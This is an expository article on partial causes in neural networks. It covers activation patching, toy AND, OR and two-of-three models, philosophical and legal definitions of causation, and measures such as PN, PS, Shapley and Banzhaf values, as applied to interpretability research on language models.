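# Partial causes in neural networks: features that affect behaviour without being necessary or sufficient for it

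## Features, interventions and the question of partial causes

A partial cause of a neural network's behaviour is a feature inside the network that influences the behaviour but is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, usually test a feature in two ways. They remove it from a computation that shows the behaviour, and call it necessary if the behaviour stops. They also add it to a computation that lacks the behaviour, and call it sufficient if the behaviour appears. Removing a partial cause doesn't stop the behaviour and adding it doesn't produce the behaviour, but these changes do shift the output, sometimes considerably.

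An engineer who tries to suppress a behaviour by deleting a feature that is only a partial cause may well find that the behaviour persists. A monitor that tracks only that feature will miss cases where the network produces the same output by another route.

### Components and the residual stream

Most of the evidence comes from language models. A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers with two main kinds of component. Attention heads move information between token positions. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the information at each position using many simple units called neurons. A component's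 activations are the numbers it computes on a particular input.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes attention heads and MLP layers as communicating through one shared channel, the residual stream. At any depth, the residual stream is the sum of the token's original vector and everything that earlier layers have added to it. Each head and each MLP layer takes its input from this sum and adds its output back in, where it stays unless a later component cancels it. GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, so 144 heads and 12 MLP layers all add to the same stream. Nothing in this architecture guarantees that a behaviour depends on a single component.

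### Features

A component is a part of the architecture. A feature is a property that the network represents in its activations, for instance that a sentence is in French or that a city lies in Texas. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, treated features as directions in the space of activations. If two features have the directions W₁ and W₂ and are active with strengths x₁ and x₂, the activation vector is

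x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

with one term for every further active feature. On this picture, removing a feature means subtracting its term, and inserting it means adding a multiple of its direction. There is a complication, which the same paper calls superposition: a network can represent more features than its activation vectors have dimensions. The directions are then only nearly at right angles, so that one active feature looks like slight activity in several others, and an edit along one direction disturbs its neighbours a little.

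Researchers have not settled what a feature is. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, concede that their own notion "remains fuzzy". *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several things called features, including single neurons, directions, and the entries of a learned dictionary. The dictionary entries come from sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that learn to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set.

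A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), defines a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts a concept and is causally relevant to the concept's presence or expression. A structure can be causally relevant whether the output depends on it heavily or only slightly. The review also warns that a structure researchers can manipulate may be only one of several representations of the same concept. For example, a direction that steers a chat model towards or away from refusing requests may not capture everything in the model that represents refusal.

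### Interventions and margins

A feature can be active every time a behaviour occurs and still do nothing to produce it. To separate causes from bystanders, researchers intervene. They run the network on an input, overwrite one activation with a substitute value, let the later layers compute from the substitute, and compare the result with the untouched run. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, write the effect as a difference:

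IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here x is the input, z is the activation under study, z₁ is the value z takes in a normal run, z₂ is the value that replaces it, and m is some measure of the output. The operator "do" marks a value that the researcher imposes. IE stands for "indirect effect", which is called indirect because z lies between the input and the output.

Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in 2024, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They identified a group of features for Texas that were active as the model produced this answer. When they suppressed these features and activated features for California instead, the completion became "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the Texas features contribute to the answer, but the answer may not depend on them alone, because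 Lindsey and colleagues report that the model also has a shortcut alongside the two-step route through Texas. Suppression in their experiments also meant clamping features to a negative multiple of their original value, which is a stronger intervention than removing them.

For the measure m, much of the literature uses a margin, the score of one answer minus the score of its rival. The text "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a book to" should continue with "Mary", and the tempting wrong answer is "John", so the margin is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A positive margin means the model gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John". *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) reports a mean margin of +3.73 for GPT-2 small on prompts of this kind.

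In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a practical guide to such experiments, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider the margin more reliable than other measures. Contributions to the residual stream change the margin almost linearly, but they don't change probabilities that way. Adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability of an answer by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting value. Counting right answers is even cruder. In their experience, many components generally contribute to a behaviour and no single one is decisive. A count of right answers can therefore make a contributor appear to have no effect if its contribution was too small to change the answer, or make one of many contributors look like the whole cause if its contribution happened to be enough.

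### Two questions and four pairs of answers

In the removal test, researchers start from a run with a margin above zero, replace the feature's activation with a baseline value, and check whether the model stops giving the answer. In the insertion test, they start from a run with a margin below zero, insert the feature's activation, and check whether the model starts giving the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda describe removal as a test of what is "necessary to maintain" a behaviour and insertion as a test of what is "sufficient to restore" it. They stress that neither property implies the other.

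A feature can be necessary for a behaviour, sufficient for it, both or neither. A feature that is both is a bottleneck, and the behaviour occurs exactly when the feature is present. If a feature is necessary but not sufficient, the behaviour also requires something else in the network. If it is sufficient but not necessary, something else can produce the behaviour without it. A feature that is neither may be irrelevant to the behaviour or may be a partial cause. The yes-or-no answers don't distinguish these two possibilities, but the size of the change in the margin often does.

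### Three toy models

Three small models illustrate these cases. In each model, a feature is either active (1) or inactive (0), and the network gives the answer when the margin is above zero. To make comparison easier, all three models have a margin of +3 when every feature is active and −3 when none is.

In the AND model the network needs both of two features, A and B. The margin is +3 when both are active and −3 otherwise. In the OR model either feature is enough: the margin is +3 when at least one of A and B is active, and −3 when neither is. The two-of-three model has features A, B and C, each of which adds 2 to a margin that starts at −3:

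margin = 2(A + B + C) − 3

Any two active features therefore produce the answer, and no single one does.

| Model | All active | All active except A | None active | Only A active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | +3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| OR | +3 | +3 | −3 | +3 |
| Two-of-three | +3 | +1 | −3 | −1 |

Feature A is necessary in the AND model, because removing it takes the margin from +3 to −3, but inserting it alone has no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this pattern with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head carries "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there raises the score of "Prize" only if it receives both words. In the OR model, A is sufficient but not necessary, because B keeps the margin at +3 when A is removed. Redundant attention heads can produce this OR pattern in real transformers.

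In the two-of-three model, A fails both tests. With all three features active, the margin is +3, and removing A lowers it to +1, so the model still gives the answer. With none active, the margin is −3, and inserting A raises it to −1, so the model still does not give the answer. A moves the margin by 2 in both cases, but whether this changes the answer depends on B and C. If B and C are both active or both inactive, the margin has the same sign with or without A. If exactly one of them is active, the margin is +1 with A and −1 without it, so A determines whether the model gives the answer.

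In the two-of-three model, B and C have four possible settings, and A determines the output in two of them. The usual tests, removal and insertion, examine the other two. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) notes that removal starts with every input of a gate switched on and insertion with every input switched off. A cannot change the model's output from either starting point. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) calls a unit that sums its inputs an ADDER gate and lists it alongside AND and OR gates. The two-of-three model is an ADDER gate with a cut-off at zero.

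Munigety's measurements give a first indication of how far trained networks resemble the two-of-three model. Munigety used a sparse autoencoder to find features in GPT-2 small that each respond to one name when that name is the right answer. Removing one such feature lowered the margin by 0.67 on average on prompts where its name was the answer, and hardly affected other prompts. Removing fifteen at once lowered the mean margin from +3.71 to +3.33, and the model still gave the right name the higher score on 98.4 per cent of the prompts. Munigety calls this an "intermediate causal regime" and conjectures that it is typical of large language models on tasks they can solve in more than one way.

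The conjecture goes well beyond the data, which cover one small model and one task. Munigety tested the features only by removing them, so the experiment does not show whether any of them would have been sufficient. Because each feature matters mainly to its own name, most of the fifteen removals had little relevance to any one prompt.

### Inputs, baselines and thresholds

A claim that a feature is necessary or sufficient is definite only once it specifies the inputs, the baseline and the threshold. Suppose that the test inputs for the two-of-three model activate A and B but never C. The margin is then +1, and removing A lowers it to −1. A is therefore necessary on these inputs, although it was dispensable when all three features were active and the network has not changed. Heimersheim and Nanda accordingly limit the results of such experiments to the prompts that researchers tested.

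The baseline is the value that replaces the activation in a removal test. Zero is the obvious choice, and common alternatives are the average activation over some set of inputs and the activation on a contrasting input. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. The choice of baseline can reverse the result of the test. Suppose again that the inputs activate A and B but not C, and that A is active on three quarters of the data used to compute the average. Setting A to zero gives a margin of −1, so the network no longer produces the answer. Setting A to its average of 0.75 gives 2(0.75 + 1 + 0) − 3 = +0.5, so the network still produces it.

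The contrasting input also determines which information the intervention removes. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, replacing activations from the prompt "The Colosseum is in" with those from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but keeps the language the same. Using activations from an Italian version of the prompt instead changes only the language.

Researchers who insert a feature also have to choose its strength. In the two-of-three model, inserting A alone at twice its normal strength raises the margin from −3 to +1. If researchers can turn features up without limit, they will find a great many sufficient causes, so it makes sense to call a feature sufficient only if it works at a strength the network itself produces.

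Moving the threshold can turn one toy model into another. If the behaviour counted as present only with a margin above +2, removing any one feature of the two-of-three model would end it, as in the AND model. If a margin above −2 were enough, inserting any one feature would produce it, as in the OR model. Some researchers do not use a threshold. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) counts a set of features as sufficient if activating it improves a model's reasoning in a language with little training data, and as necessary if suppressing it worsens reasoning in a language with plenty. The paper notes that it does not use these words in their logical sense. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) reports both the shift in a margin and the share of predictions that flip. Feature A of the two-of-three model is both necessary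 and sufficient if any shift in the right direction is enough, but neither if the answer has to change.

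## Defining a partial cause and its degree

With all three features of the two-of-three model active, removing A lowers the margin from +3 to +1, and the network still gives the same answer. Whether A helped to cause that answer depends on how we define a cause. Philosophers and legal scholars have argued for decades about cases with the same structure, such as elections won by more votes than the winner needed, and A is a cause under some of their definitions but not others. Other researchers instead assign a number to how much a cause contributes, but these numbers also differ because they measure different things.

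### Dependence and influence

Lawyers use a "but-for" test, under which A caused the answer if the network would not have given it without A. The philosopher David Lewis built a theory of causation on a similar idea in 1973. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, quotes Lewis's definition, under which an event E causally depends on an event C if E would have occurred had C occurred, and "if C had not occurred, then E would not have occurred". When both events have happened, only the second condition can fail, and checking it amounts to the removal test. A therefore passes only in the AND model, and in the two-of-three model the answer does not depend on any single feature.

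Lewis did not require every cause to pass this test. He also counted an event as a cause if a chain of events connects it to the effect and each event in the chain depends on the one before. A does not qualify this way either. The margin is exactly +3 only because of A, since without A it would be +1. But the answer does not depend on the margin being exactly +3, because the network gives the same answer at +1.

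Mueller argues that dependence usually fails to carry through causal chains in neural networks, because counterfactual dependence is not transitive. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the survival doesn't depend on the boulder, since the hiker would have lived without it. Dependence is sure to carry through a chain if the upstream event can produce every possible value of the intermediate event and every path to the final effect runs through the intermediate one. Mueller considers both conditions unlikely in a network, except at a bottleneck, because many neurons influence each later neuron and many paths bypass any given neuron.

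This matters when researchers decide which features to keep in a causal diagram. Earlier work on Pythia 70M, a small language model, had traced how the model continues a numbered list. The resulting circuit included a layer-3 feature that promotes the next number, but it didn't show how the model computes that feature, because the method kept only features that affected the final output. Mueller ran the same method again, but measured effects on the activation of the layer-3 feature instead of on the output. He found features for particular numbers in layer 0, for sequences of numbers in layer 1 and for increasing sequences in layer 2. He also found features for citations in square brackets, which may only reflect the texts in the test set. A feature can thus contribute to an intermediate step even when its effect on the output is too small to detect, though Mueller calls this case an anecdote.

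By 2000 Lewis had moved to a broader notion, influence. In Mueller's paraphrase, a cause may affect how or when an event occurs, not only whether it does. If the size of the margin counts as part of how the network answers, A is a cause in the two-of-three model, because the margin is +3 with A, +2 with A at half strength and +1 without it. The OR model still has no cause, because its margin stays at +3 whichever single feature researchers remove. Under this definition, features therefore count as causes when their effects add, but not when they duplicate each other completely.

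Mueller accepts that influence makes partial causes easier to handle, but objects that researchers often discard the extra information. They measure continuous effects, choose a cut-off, and report a circuit in which each component is either in or out. The circuit therefore leaves out a feature just below the cut-off, as it would a feature with no effect.

### Parts of a sufficient condition

Another tradition treats a cause as part of a combination of conditions. In *Causes and Conditions*, Mackie (1965) discusses investigators who conclude that a short-circuit caused a house fire. The short-circuit was not necessary for a fire, since an overturned oil stove could have started one. Nor was it sufficient, since the fire also needed inflammable material nearby and no working sprinkler in the right place. The short-circuit and these other conditions were sufficient together, but the other conditions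 were not sufficient without it. Mackie describes such a cause as "an insufficient but necessary part of a condition which is itself unnecessary but sufficient", and calls it an INUS condition after the initials.

The formal version says that A is an INUS condition of a result if, for some X and some Y, the result occurs exactly when

(A and X) or Y

holds, while neither A nor X is sufficient by itself. In the two-of-three model X is "B or C" and Y is "B and C", so A meets the definition, and so do B and C by symmetry. The AND model has no alternative route Y, and in the OR model A needs no partner X. Mackie says of such cases only that A is "at least" an INUS condition. Of the three toy models, then, only the two-of-three model contains INUS conditions in the strict sense.

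Under Mackie's definition, an INUS condition can be necessary for an outcome but not sufficient for it. Suppose a network answers yes whenever A is active together with either B or C, and otherwise answers no. A is in both combinations, so the network cannot answer yes without it, but A is still an INUS condition. A feature that can change the answer from no to yes is a partial cause if it is an INUS condition and is not necessary for a yes.

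Whether A is an INUS condition is a fact about the network in general. To say that A caused the answer in a particular run, Mackie also requires that A was active, that its partners X were present, and that every alternative in Y not involving A was absent. A meets these requirements when only A and B are active, but not when all three features are active, because B and C together form a complete alternative. Taken at face value, the requirements therefore imply that A can cause the answer but did not cause it when all three were active. Mackie presents them as what such causal statements often imply, not as their full meaning, and mentions special cases in which a cause is redundant.

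*INUS Conditions and Justification* applies the definition to a school test with six questions, in which a pupil shows mastery by getting at least five right. No particular question has to be answered correctly, but each correct answer is an INUS condition of mastery. Seven of the 64 possible patterns of right and wrong answers show mastery. In six of them, the pupil gets exactly five right and would not have shown mastery with one fewer. In the seventh, the pupil gets all six right and would still have shown mastery with any one of them wrong. Similarly, a two-of-three network with every feature active would give the same output if any one feature were inactive.

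Legal scholars need an answer in such cases, because a court can't excuse every defendant on the ground that the others did enough damage without them. *Causation in Tort Law* (Wright, 1985) proposed the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A condition passes if it belongs to a set of conditions that were actually present and were sufficient for the result, but would not have been sufficient without it. In the two-of-three model, A passes because A and B form such a set, even though C was also active. A also passes in the OR model, where it forms a sufficient set by itself, and in the AND model, where it forms one with B.

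Wikisum's *Wright*, an unsigned set of notes on the article, gives an example that resembles a neural threshold. Seven polluters each release one unit of a pollutant, and five units are enough to cause the injury. No polluter passes the but-for test, since the other six units would still have caused the injury, but each passes the NESS test because it and any four others form a set that is just sufficient.

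### Changing the circumstances

In 2001, Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of causation that keeps the but-for test but allows it to be run in altered circumstances. They revised it in 2005. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) restates both versions and proposes a stricter one. All three describe a situation by variables and by equations that determine each variable's value from the others. They also require that the cause and the effect both happened, and that the cause contains nothing superfluous. For example, dropping a lit cigarette can be a cause of a fire, but dropping it and sneezing can't, because the sneeze is superfluous.

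The central condition of the earlier versions includes the requirement

(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ

Here M is the model, u is the context (for a network, the input), X is the suspected cause and x′ is some other value for it. W is a set of other variables, w is the values the researcher gives them, and ¬φ means that the effect does not occur. The formula requires that some change to X, perhaps combined with changes to W, would prevent the effect. A further clause requires the effect to still occur when W is changed but X keeps its actual value. To test A in the two-of-three model, a researcher can choose B as W and switch it off. The margin is then +1 with A and −1 without it, so A is a cause.

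Halpern's modified definition forbids this move, because "the only settings of variables allowed are ones that occurred in the actual situation". B was active, so the researcher may hold it active but may not switch it off to test A. A alone is therefore not a cause. A and B together are a cause, because switching off both leaves only C and a margin of −1. A and C together are another. Halpern calls each member of such a joint cause "part" of a cause. A and B are also parts of a cause in the OR model, which Halpern illustrates with a forest fire that either lightning or an arsonist's match could have started alone. In the AND version, where the fire needs both, each is a cause by itself.

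Halpern gives a good argument for the stricter rule, using the example of a lamp with three switches, each of which can be set to −1, 0 or 1. The lamp is on if at least two switches have the same setting. Switches B and C are at −1 and A is at 1, so the lamp is on. A matches neither of the others and seems to have no part in the result. But A is still a cause under the earlier definitions, because if B had been at 1, moving A from 1 to 0 would have switched the lamp off. Similarly, a researcher who is allowed to alter the circumstances freely can credit a feature with an effect that it would have had only in some other run.

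Freezing variables at their actual values can also help identify causes that the but-for test misses. Suppose two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so Suzy's throw fails the but-for test. But Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If a researcher holds that fact fixed and removes Suzy's throw, the bottle stays whole, so Suzy's throw counts as a cause. Removing Billy's throw while holding actual values fixed never changes the outcome.

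Whether a feature is a cause or only part of one depends on which variables the model contains. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, point out that C may cause E in one structural model but not in a very similar one. Suppose someone adds four variables to the two-of-three model, one for each pattern that leads to the answer: all three features active, only A and B, only A and C, only B and C. With all features active, only the variable for all three is on. If a researcher freezes the other three variables at "off" and removes A, no pattern remains and the network gives no answer. A is now a full cause even on the strict definition. Halpern defends this result by arguing that anyone who includes such variables evidently cares about the mechanism as well as the outcome. In a real network, later neurons might respond to particular combinations of earlier features. Whether A is a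 cause or part of one can then depend on whether researchers treat those neurons as separate variables.

The table gives the verdict on A under each definition when all features are active.

| Definition | AND | OR | Two-of-three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis, dependence | cause | not a cause | not a cause |
| Lewis, influence on the margin | cause | not a cause | cause |
| Mackie, INUS condition | at least INUS | at least INUS | INUS |
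| Wright, NESS test | cause | cause | cause |
| Halpern and Pearl, 2001 and 2005 | cause | cause | cause |
| Halpern, 2015 | cause | part of a cause | part of a cause |

The AND model, where removing A stops the behaviour, is the only one in which all the definitions count A as a cause. Halpern knows of no convincing way to argue that one definition is right, and asks only that a definition be useful. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, counts dozens of papers that try to improve on Pearl's account. Beckers also examines twelve definitions based on sufficiency and finds that one is equivalent to Halpern's 2015 definition. Theories based on removal and theories based on sufficient sets are therefore more alike than their terminology suggests.

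### The probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

For an engineer it often matters less whether A was a cause in one run than how often removing or inserting it would change the result. Pearl defined three probabilities for this purpose in 1999. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper that first appeared in 2000, state them for a cause x and an outcome y. A prime marks absence, and y[x] below means that y occurs when someone imposes x:

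PN = P(y′[x′] | x, y)

PS = P(y[x] | x′, y′)

PNS = P(y[x] and y′[x′])

The probability of necessity (PN) is the share of runs in which removing the feature would stop the answer, counting only runs where the feature is active and the network gives the answer. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the share in which inserting the feature would produce the answer, counting only runs that lack both. The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the share of all runs in which the network would give the answer with the feature but not without it.

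If each feature is active half the time, independently of the others, the two-of-three model has eight equally likely settings. In three of them, A is active and the network gives the answer: A with B, A with C, and all three. Removing A stops the answer in two of these, so PN is 2/3. In three other settings, A is inactive and the network doesn't give the answer: B alone, C alone, and no feature active. Inserting A produces the answer in two of these, so PS is also 2/3. The answer depends on A when exactly one of B and C is active, which happens half the time, so PNS is 1/2.

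In the AND model PN is 1, because A is active in every run with the answer and removing it always stops the answer. PS is 1/2, because inserting A helps only if B is already active. The OR model reverses the two values. PNS is 1/2 in all three models, since A decides the answer in half the settings of each. It therefore can't show whether a feature matters because the network always needs it, because it is enough by itself, or because it tips a balance. PN and PS separate these cases. Tian and Pearl give the relation between the three quantities:

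PNS = P(x, y) · PN + P(x′, y′) · PS

For the two-of-three model this is 3/8 · 2/3 + 3/8 · 2/3 = 1/2. The AND model gives the answer less often, so its high PN gets little weight and its moderate PS gets more, and the total is again 1/2.

These probabilities depend on how often the other features are active. If B and C are each active 90 per cent of the time, the PN of A falls to about 0.18 and its PS rises to about 0.95. If they are each active 10 per cent of the time, PN is about 0.95 and PS is about 0.18. The same feature can therefore look almost sufficient on one set of inputs and almost necessary on another. It is a partial cause on any set of inputs where PN and PS are both below 1 and PNS is above zero.

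These quantities are hard to measure in medicine because a patient either took a drug or did not, and nobody observes what would have happened otherwise. Tian and Pearl therefore derive upper and lower bounds, and show that the bounds coincide if the cause never prevents the outcome and is unconfounded, meaning that nothing else drives both cause and outcome. PN is then 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the relative risk, the probability of the outcome with the cause divided by its probability without it. In the two-of-three model, the network gives the answer in 3/4 of runs with A and 1/4 of runs without it, so RR is 3 and PN is 2/3, which matches the count above. Courts have often required a relative risk above 2 before holding a defendant responsible, which under these conditions means a PN above one half.

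*Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) still uses Pearl's definitions and tightens the bounds on these probabilities with incomplete knowledge of the causal structure. *Probabilities of Causation with Nonbinary Treatment and Effect* (2022) extends them to causes and effects with more than two values, which suits activations better because they are rarely just on or off. Researchers who study networks have an easier task because they can run the same input with and without the feature and count the results.

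Munigety removed fifteen name features from GPT-2 small, which allows a rough estimate of PN. The removal turned a right answer into a wrong one on at most 1.6 per cent of the prompts, so PN for the whole group is close to zero, although this is little evidence about the PN of an individual name's feature. The experiment doesn't provide an estimate of PS.

Biologists often call a group of neurons "necessary and sufficient" for a behaviour when silencing the neurons stops it and stimulating them evokes it. Critics object that in logic the phrase means that the behaviour occurs exactly when the neurons are active, which the two experiments do not establish. Silencing shows that an animal needed the neurons in the situation tested, while stimulation shows that they can trigger the behaviour in an animal whose other neurons are intact and may contribute much of the effect. Defenders can reply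 that everyone in the field understands the phrase as shorthand for the pair of experiments. PN and PS avoid the difficulty because each is defined for a specified set of runs.

### Responsibility and shares of the credit

PN and PS average over many runs. Chockler and Halpern wanted a degree for a single case. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, compare an election won by 11 votes to 0 with one won by 6 to 5. On the Halpern–Pearl definition of 2001 everyone who voted for the winner is a cause of the victory in both elections, but each voter seems to matter less in the landslide. Their degree of responsibility is

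1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes after which the result would depend on the cause in question. In the 6–5 election one changed vote reverses the result, so k is 0 and each winning voter has responsibility 1. At 11–0, five others would have to change sides before a single vote became decisive, and responsibility falls to 1/6. Anything that isn't a cause has responsibility 0.

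In the two-of-three model with all features active, a single change, switching off B or C, makes the answer depend on A, so A's responsibility is 1/2. It is also 1/2 in the OR model, and 1 in the AND model. If a network gives its answer when at least m of n equal features are active, and all n are active, each has responsibility 1/(n − m + 1). Each of Wright's seven polluters has responsibility 1/3. Responsibility measures how far the actual run was from one in which the feature would have been decisive, so it does not depend on how often other runs occur. The features' responsibilities need not add up to 1. In the two-of-three model, they add up to 1.5.

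Game theory offers values that come from a different problem, that of assessing each player's part in what a group achieves together. For a network, let v(S) be 1 if the network gives the answer when exactly the features in the set S are active, and 0 if it doesn't. The contribution of A to a set S that lacks it is v(S ∪ {A}) − v(S). Lloyd Shapley proposed one way of averaging these contributions in 1953, and John Banzhaf proposed another in 1965 as a measure of voting power:

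Shapley value of A = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {A}) − v(S) ]

Banzhaf value of A = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) · Σ [ v(S ∪ {A}) − v(S) ]

Both sums run over all sets S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in S, and n is the total number of features. The factorials in the Shapley value count the orders in which the features can be switched on one at a time. The Shapley value of A is its average contribution, over all these orders, when it is switched on. In the two-of-three model, the answer appears when the second feature is switched on. A comes second in a third of all orders, so its Shapley value is 1/3. The Banzhaf value of A is its average contribution when each of the other features is independently on or off with equal probability. A makes a difference in two of the four settings of B and C, so its Banzhaf value is 1/2.

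The values differ because they weight the same four settings differently. A contributes only when exactly one other feature is active, which happens in two of the settings. The Banzhaf value weights all four settings equally, so these two count for half. The Shapley value gives equal weight to the cases of zero, one and two other active features, so the case of exactly one counts for a third. Both weightings are valid. Shapley values are suitable for dividing credit because they always add up to the difference between the full network and the empty one. The Banzhaf values of the three features add up to 1.5, so they are not shares of a total, but each is the fraction of settings in which its feature contributes. When features are active half the time, independently, and never prevent the answer, the Banzhaf value equals PNS.

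| Measure for A | AND | OR | Two-of-three |
|---|---|---|---|
| PN | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| PS | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| PNS | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Responsibility, all features active | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Banzhaf value | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The Shapley value doesn't distinguish AND from OR, and it is lower in the two-of-three model only because three features share the credit instead of two. PN on the relevant inputs is the right measure for an engineer who wants to know whether deleting a feature will stop a behaviour. Someone comparing the contributions of many features to one behaviour may prefer the Shapley value, and someone examining a single surprising output needs a measure for single runs, such as responsibility.

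### The cost of testing combinations

Measures that consider the settings of other features become harder to compute as the number of features grows, because n features have 2ⁿ possible combinations of active and inactive. A computer can work through the 8 combinations in the two-of-three model and the 32,768 for Munigety's fifteen name features, but the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³. Mueller considers testing every combination infeasible even with fast approximations, and suggests greedy search as a compromise. This search finds the component with the largest effect, keeps it removed, and repeats. It works well in the two-of-three model, where the first removal already lowers the margin, but it can't identify a first component in the OR model, because removing either feature has no effect until the other is gone.

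Random sampling avoids this difficulty. To estimate a Banzhaf value, researchers can set the other features at random, run the network with and without A, and average the difference over many repetitions. If A never prevents the answer, 10,000 repetitions give a standard error of at most 0.005, however many features there are. To estimate Shapley values, researchers can remove every feature and then restore them one at a time in a random order. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so each order takes 145 runs and gives one sample for every head. A thousand orders take 145,000 runs, which is feasible for a model of this size.

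The estimates may still be too rough to be useful. Suppose the network gives the answer with all heads in place but not with all of them removed, and restoring a head never makes the answer disappear. Then exactly one head in each order brings about the answer, so the average Shapley value across the 144 heads is 1/144, or about 0.007. After a thousand orders, the estimate for a head with this value has a standard error of about 0.0026, more than a third of the value. Sampling easily finds a head that is decisive in a tenth of all orders, but ranking many small contributors takes far more runs. Using the margin as the measure helps, because each run then produces a number instead of a yes or no.

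Removing a random combination of heads, such as half of them, may also put the network in a state that no input would produce, and more computing doesn't fix this. Mueller repeats an example from the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda in which two neurons' activations always lie on a circle. Replacing both with their averages moves them off the circle, to its centre. A value averaged over many such states partly describes how the network behaves when damaged.

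### Why researchers keep counterfactual tests

Mueller also considers several theories of causation that don't rely on removing or changing things, and so might avoid these difficulties. Regularity theories define causes by what regularly accompanies an effect, and in practice they would count strong correlations as causes. Inferential theories, among which Mueller includes Mackie's, are based on rules by which certain causes always lead to certain effects. Recent versions deal explicitly with overdetermination, but Mueller doubts that researchers could gather evidence for such rules that separates causes from close correlates. Another theory treats causation as the transfer of a conserved quantity, such as momentum between billiard balls, but it is unclear what that quantity would be in a transformer. A further theory defines a cause as whatever makes the effect shorter to describe, which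 might pick out variables that describe the computation without carrying it out.

Mueller concludes that researchers should keep counterfactual tests and interpret them more carefully. Many of the rival theories arose because counterfactuals are hard to observe in the world. This problem largely disappears in a neural network, where researchers can see every activation and connection, replace any value, and rerun the same input. The remaining practical problem is choosing the right interventions from a very large number. Mueller recommends testing features by insertion as well as removal, using more varied inputs, and developing search methods on small networks built with known redundancy and preemption.

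This is a convincing case for interventions as a source of evidence, but it doesn't settle which definition of a cause to adopt. A researcher can also use interventions to apply the NESS test, by running the network with only A and B active, running it again with only B, and comparing the results. The same method works for Mackie's conditions in any network small enough to test. Mueller's concern that the evidence for inferential theories may not go beyond correlation applies much less to a researcher who sets the network's activations than to one who only observes them. Each definition that counts A as a cause of the answer itself in the two-of-three model involves checking what happens when B or C is missing, a change in circumstances that the simple but-for test leaves out.

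## Removing a feature and inserting it: what each test measures

Removal and insertion tests both overwrite an activation and let the later layers recompute from the new value. The two tests start from different runs, and researchers can choose among several replacement values. Isolation tests remove everything except a chosen part of the network. Because of these choices, two researchers can each run a sound test on the same feature and disagree about whether it is necessary for the behaviour.

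### Removal

In a removal test, researchers run the same input twice, once normally and once with a baseline value in place of the feature's activation. The difference between the two margins is the effect of the removal.

A zero baseline deletes everything a component adds to the residual stream, including any constant amount it adds on every input. A baseline averaged over a dataset keeps this constant and deletes only what varies between inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled than zero. But *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) points out that no input produces the average activation. A resampled baseline comes from a run on another real input, so it is at least a value the network can produce.

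Resampling also tests only what differs between the two inputs. If researchers run "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with activations from "Joe Biden is the leader of", they can't detect components that register the need for a country, because the correct answer to both prompts is a country. A component can therefore be essential to the answer and still show no effect in this test.

Features from a sparse autoencoder need an extra precaution, because the autoencoder's weighted sum of directions never matches the original activation h exactly. If researchers set one weight to zero and put the sum back into the network, they delete this error along with the feature. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, give the edit that avoids the problem:

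h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

D contains the directions, z contains the original weights, and z′ contains the edited weights. The edit changes only the chosen feature's term and leaves the error unchanged.

### Insertion

An insertion test uses two inputs, a clean one that produces the behaviour and a corrupted one that does not. Researchers run the model on the clean input and save the feature's activation. They then run it on the corrupted input, replace the feature's activation with the saved value, and check whether the behaviour appears. They call this denoising. Noising swaps the two inputs, which makes it a removal test with a resampled baseline.

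Some early studies made the corrupted run by adding random noise to the vectors that represent the clean prompt. This avoids writing a second prompt, but Heimersheim and Nanda report that the result depends heavily on the amount of noise. With slightly less noise than the original experiments used, the model can produce the right completion even when no clean activations are patched in. Steering needs no second run. Researchers choose a multiple of a feature's direction and add it to the activation.

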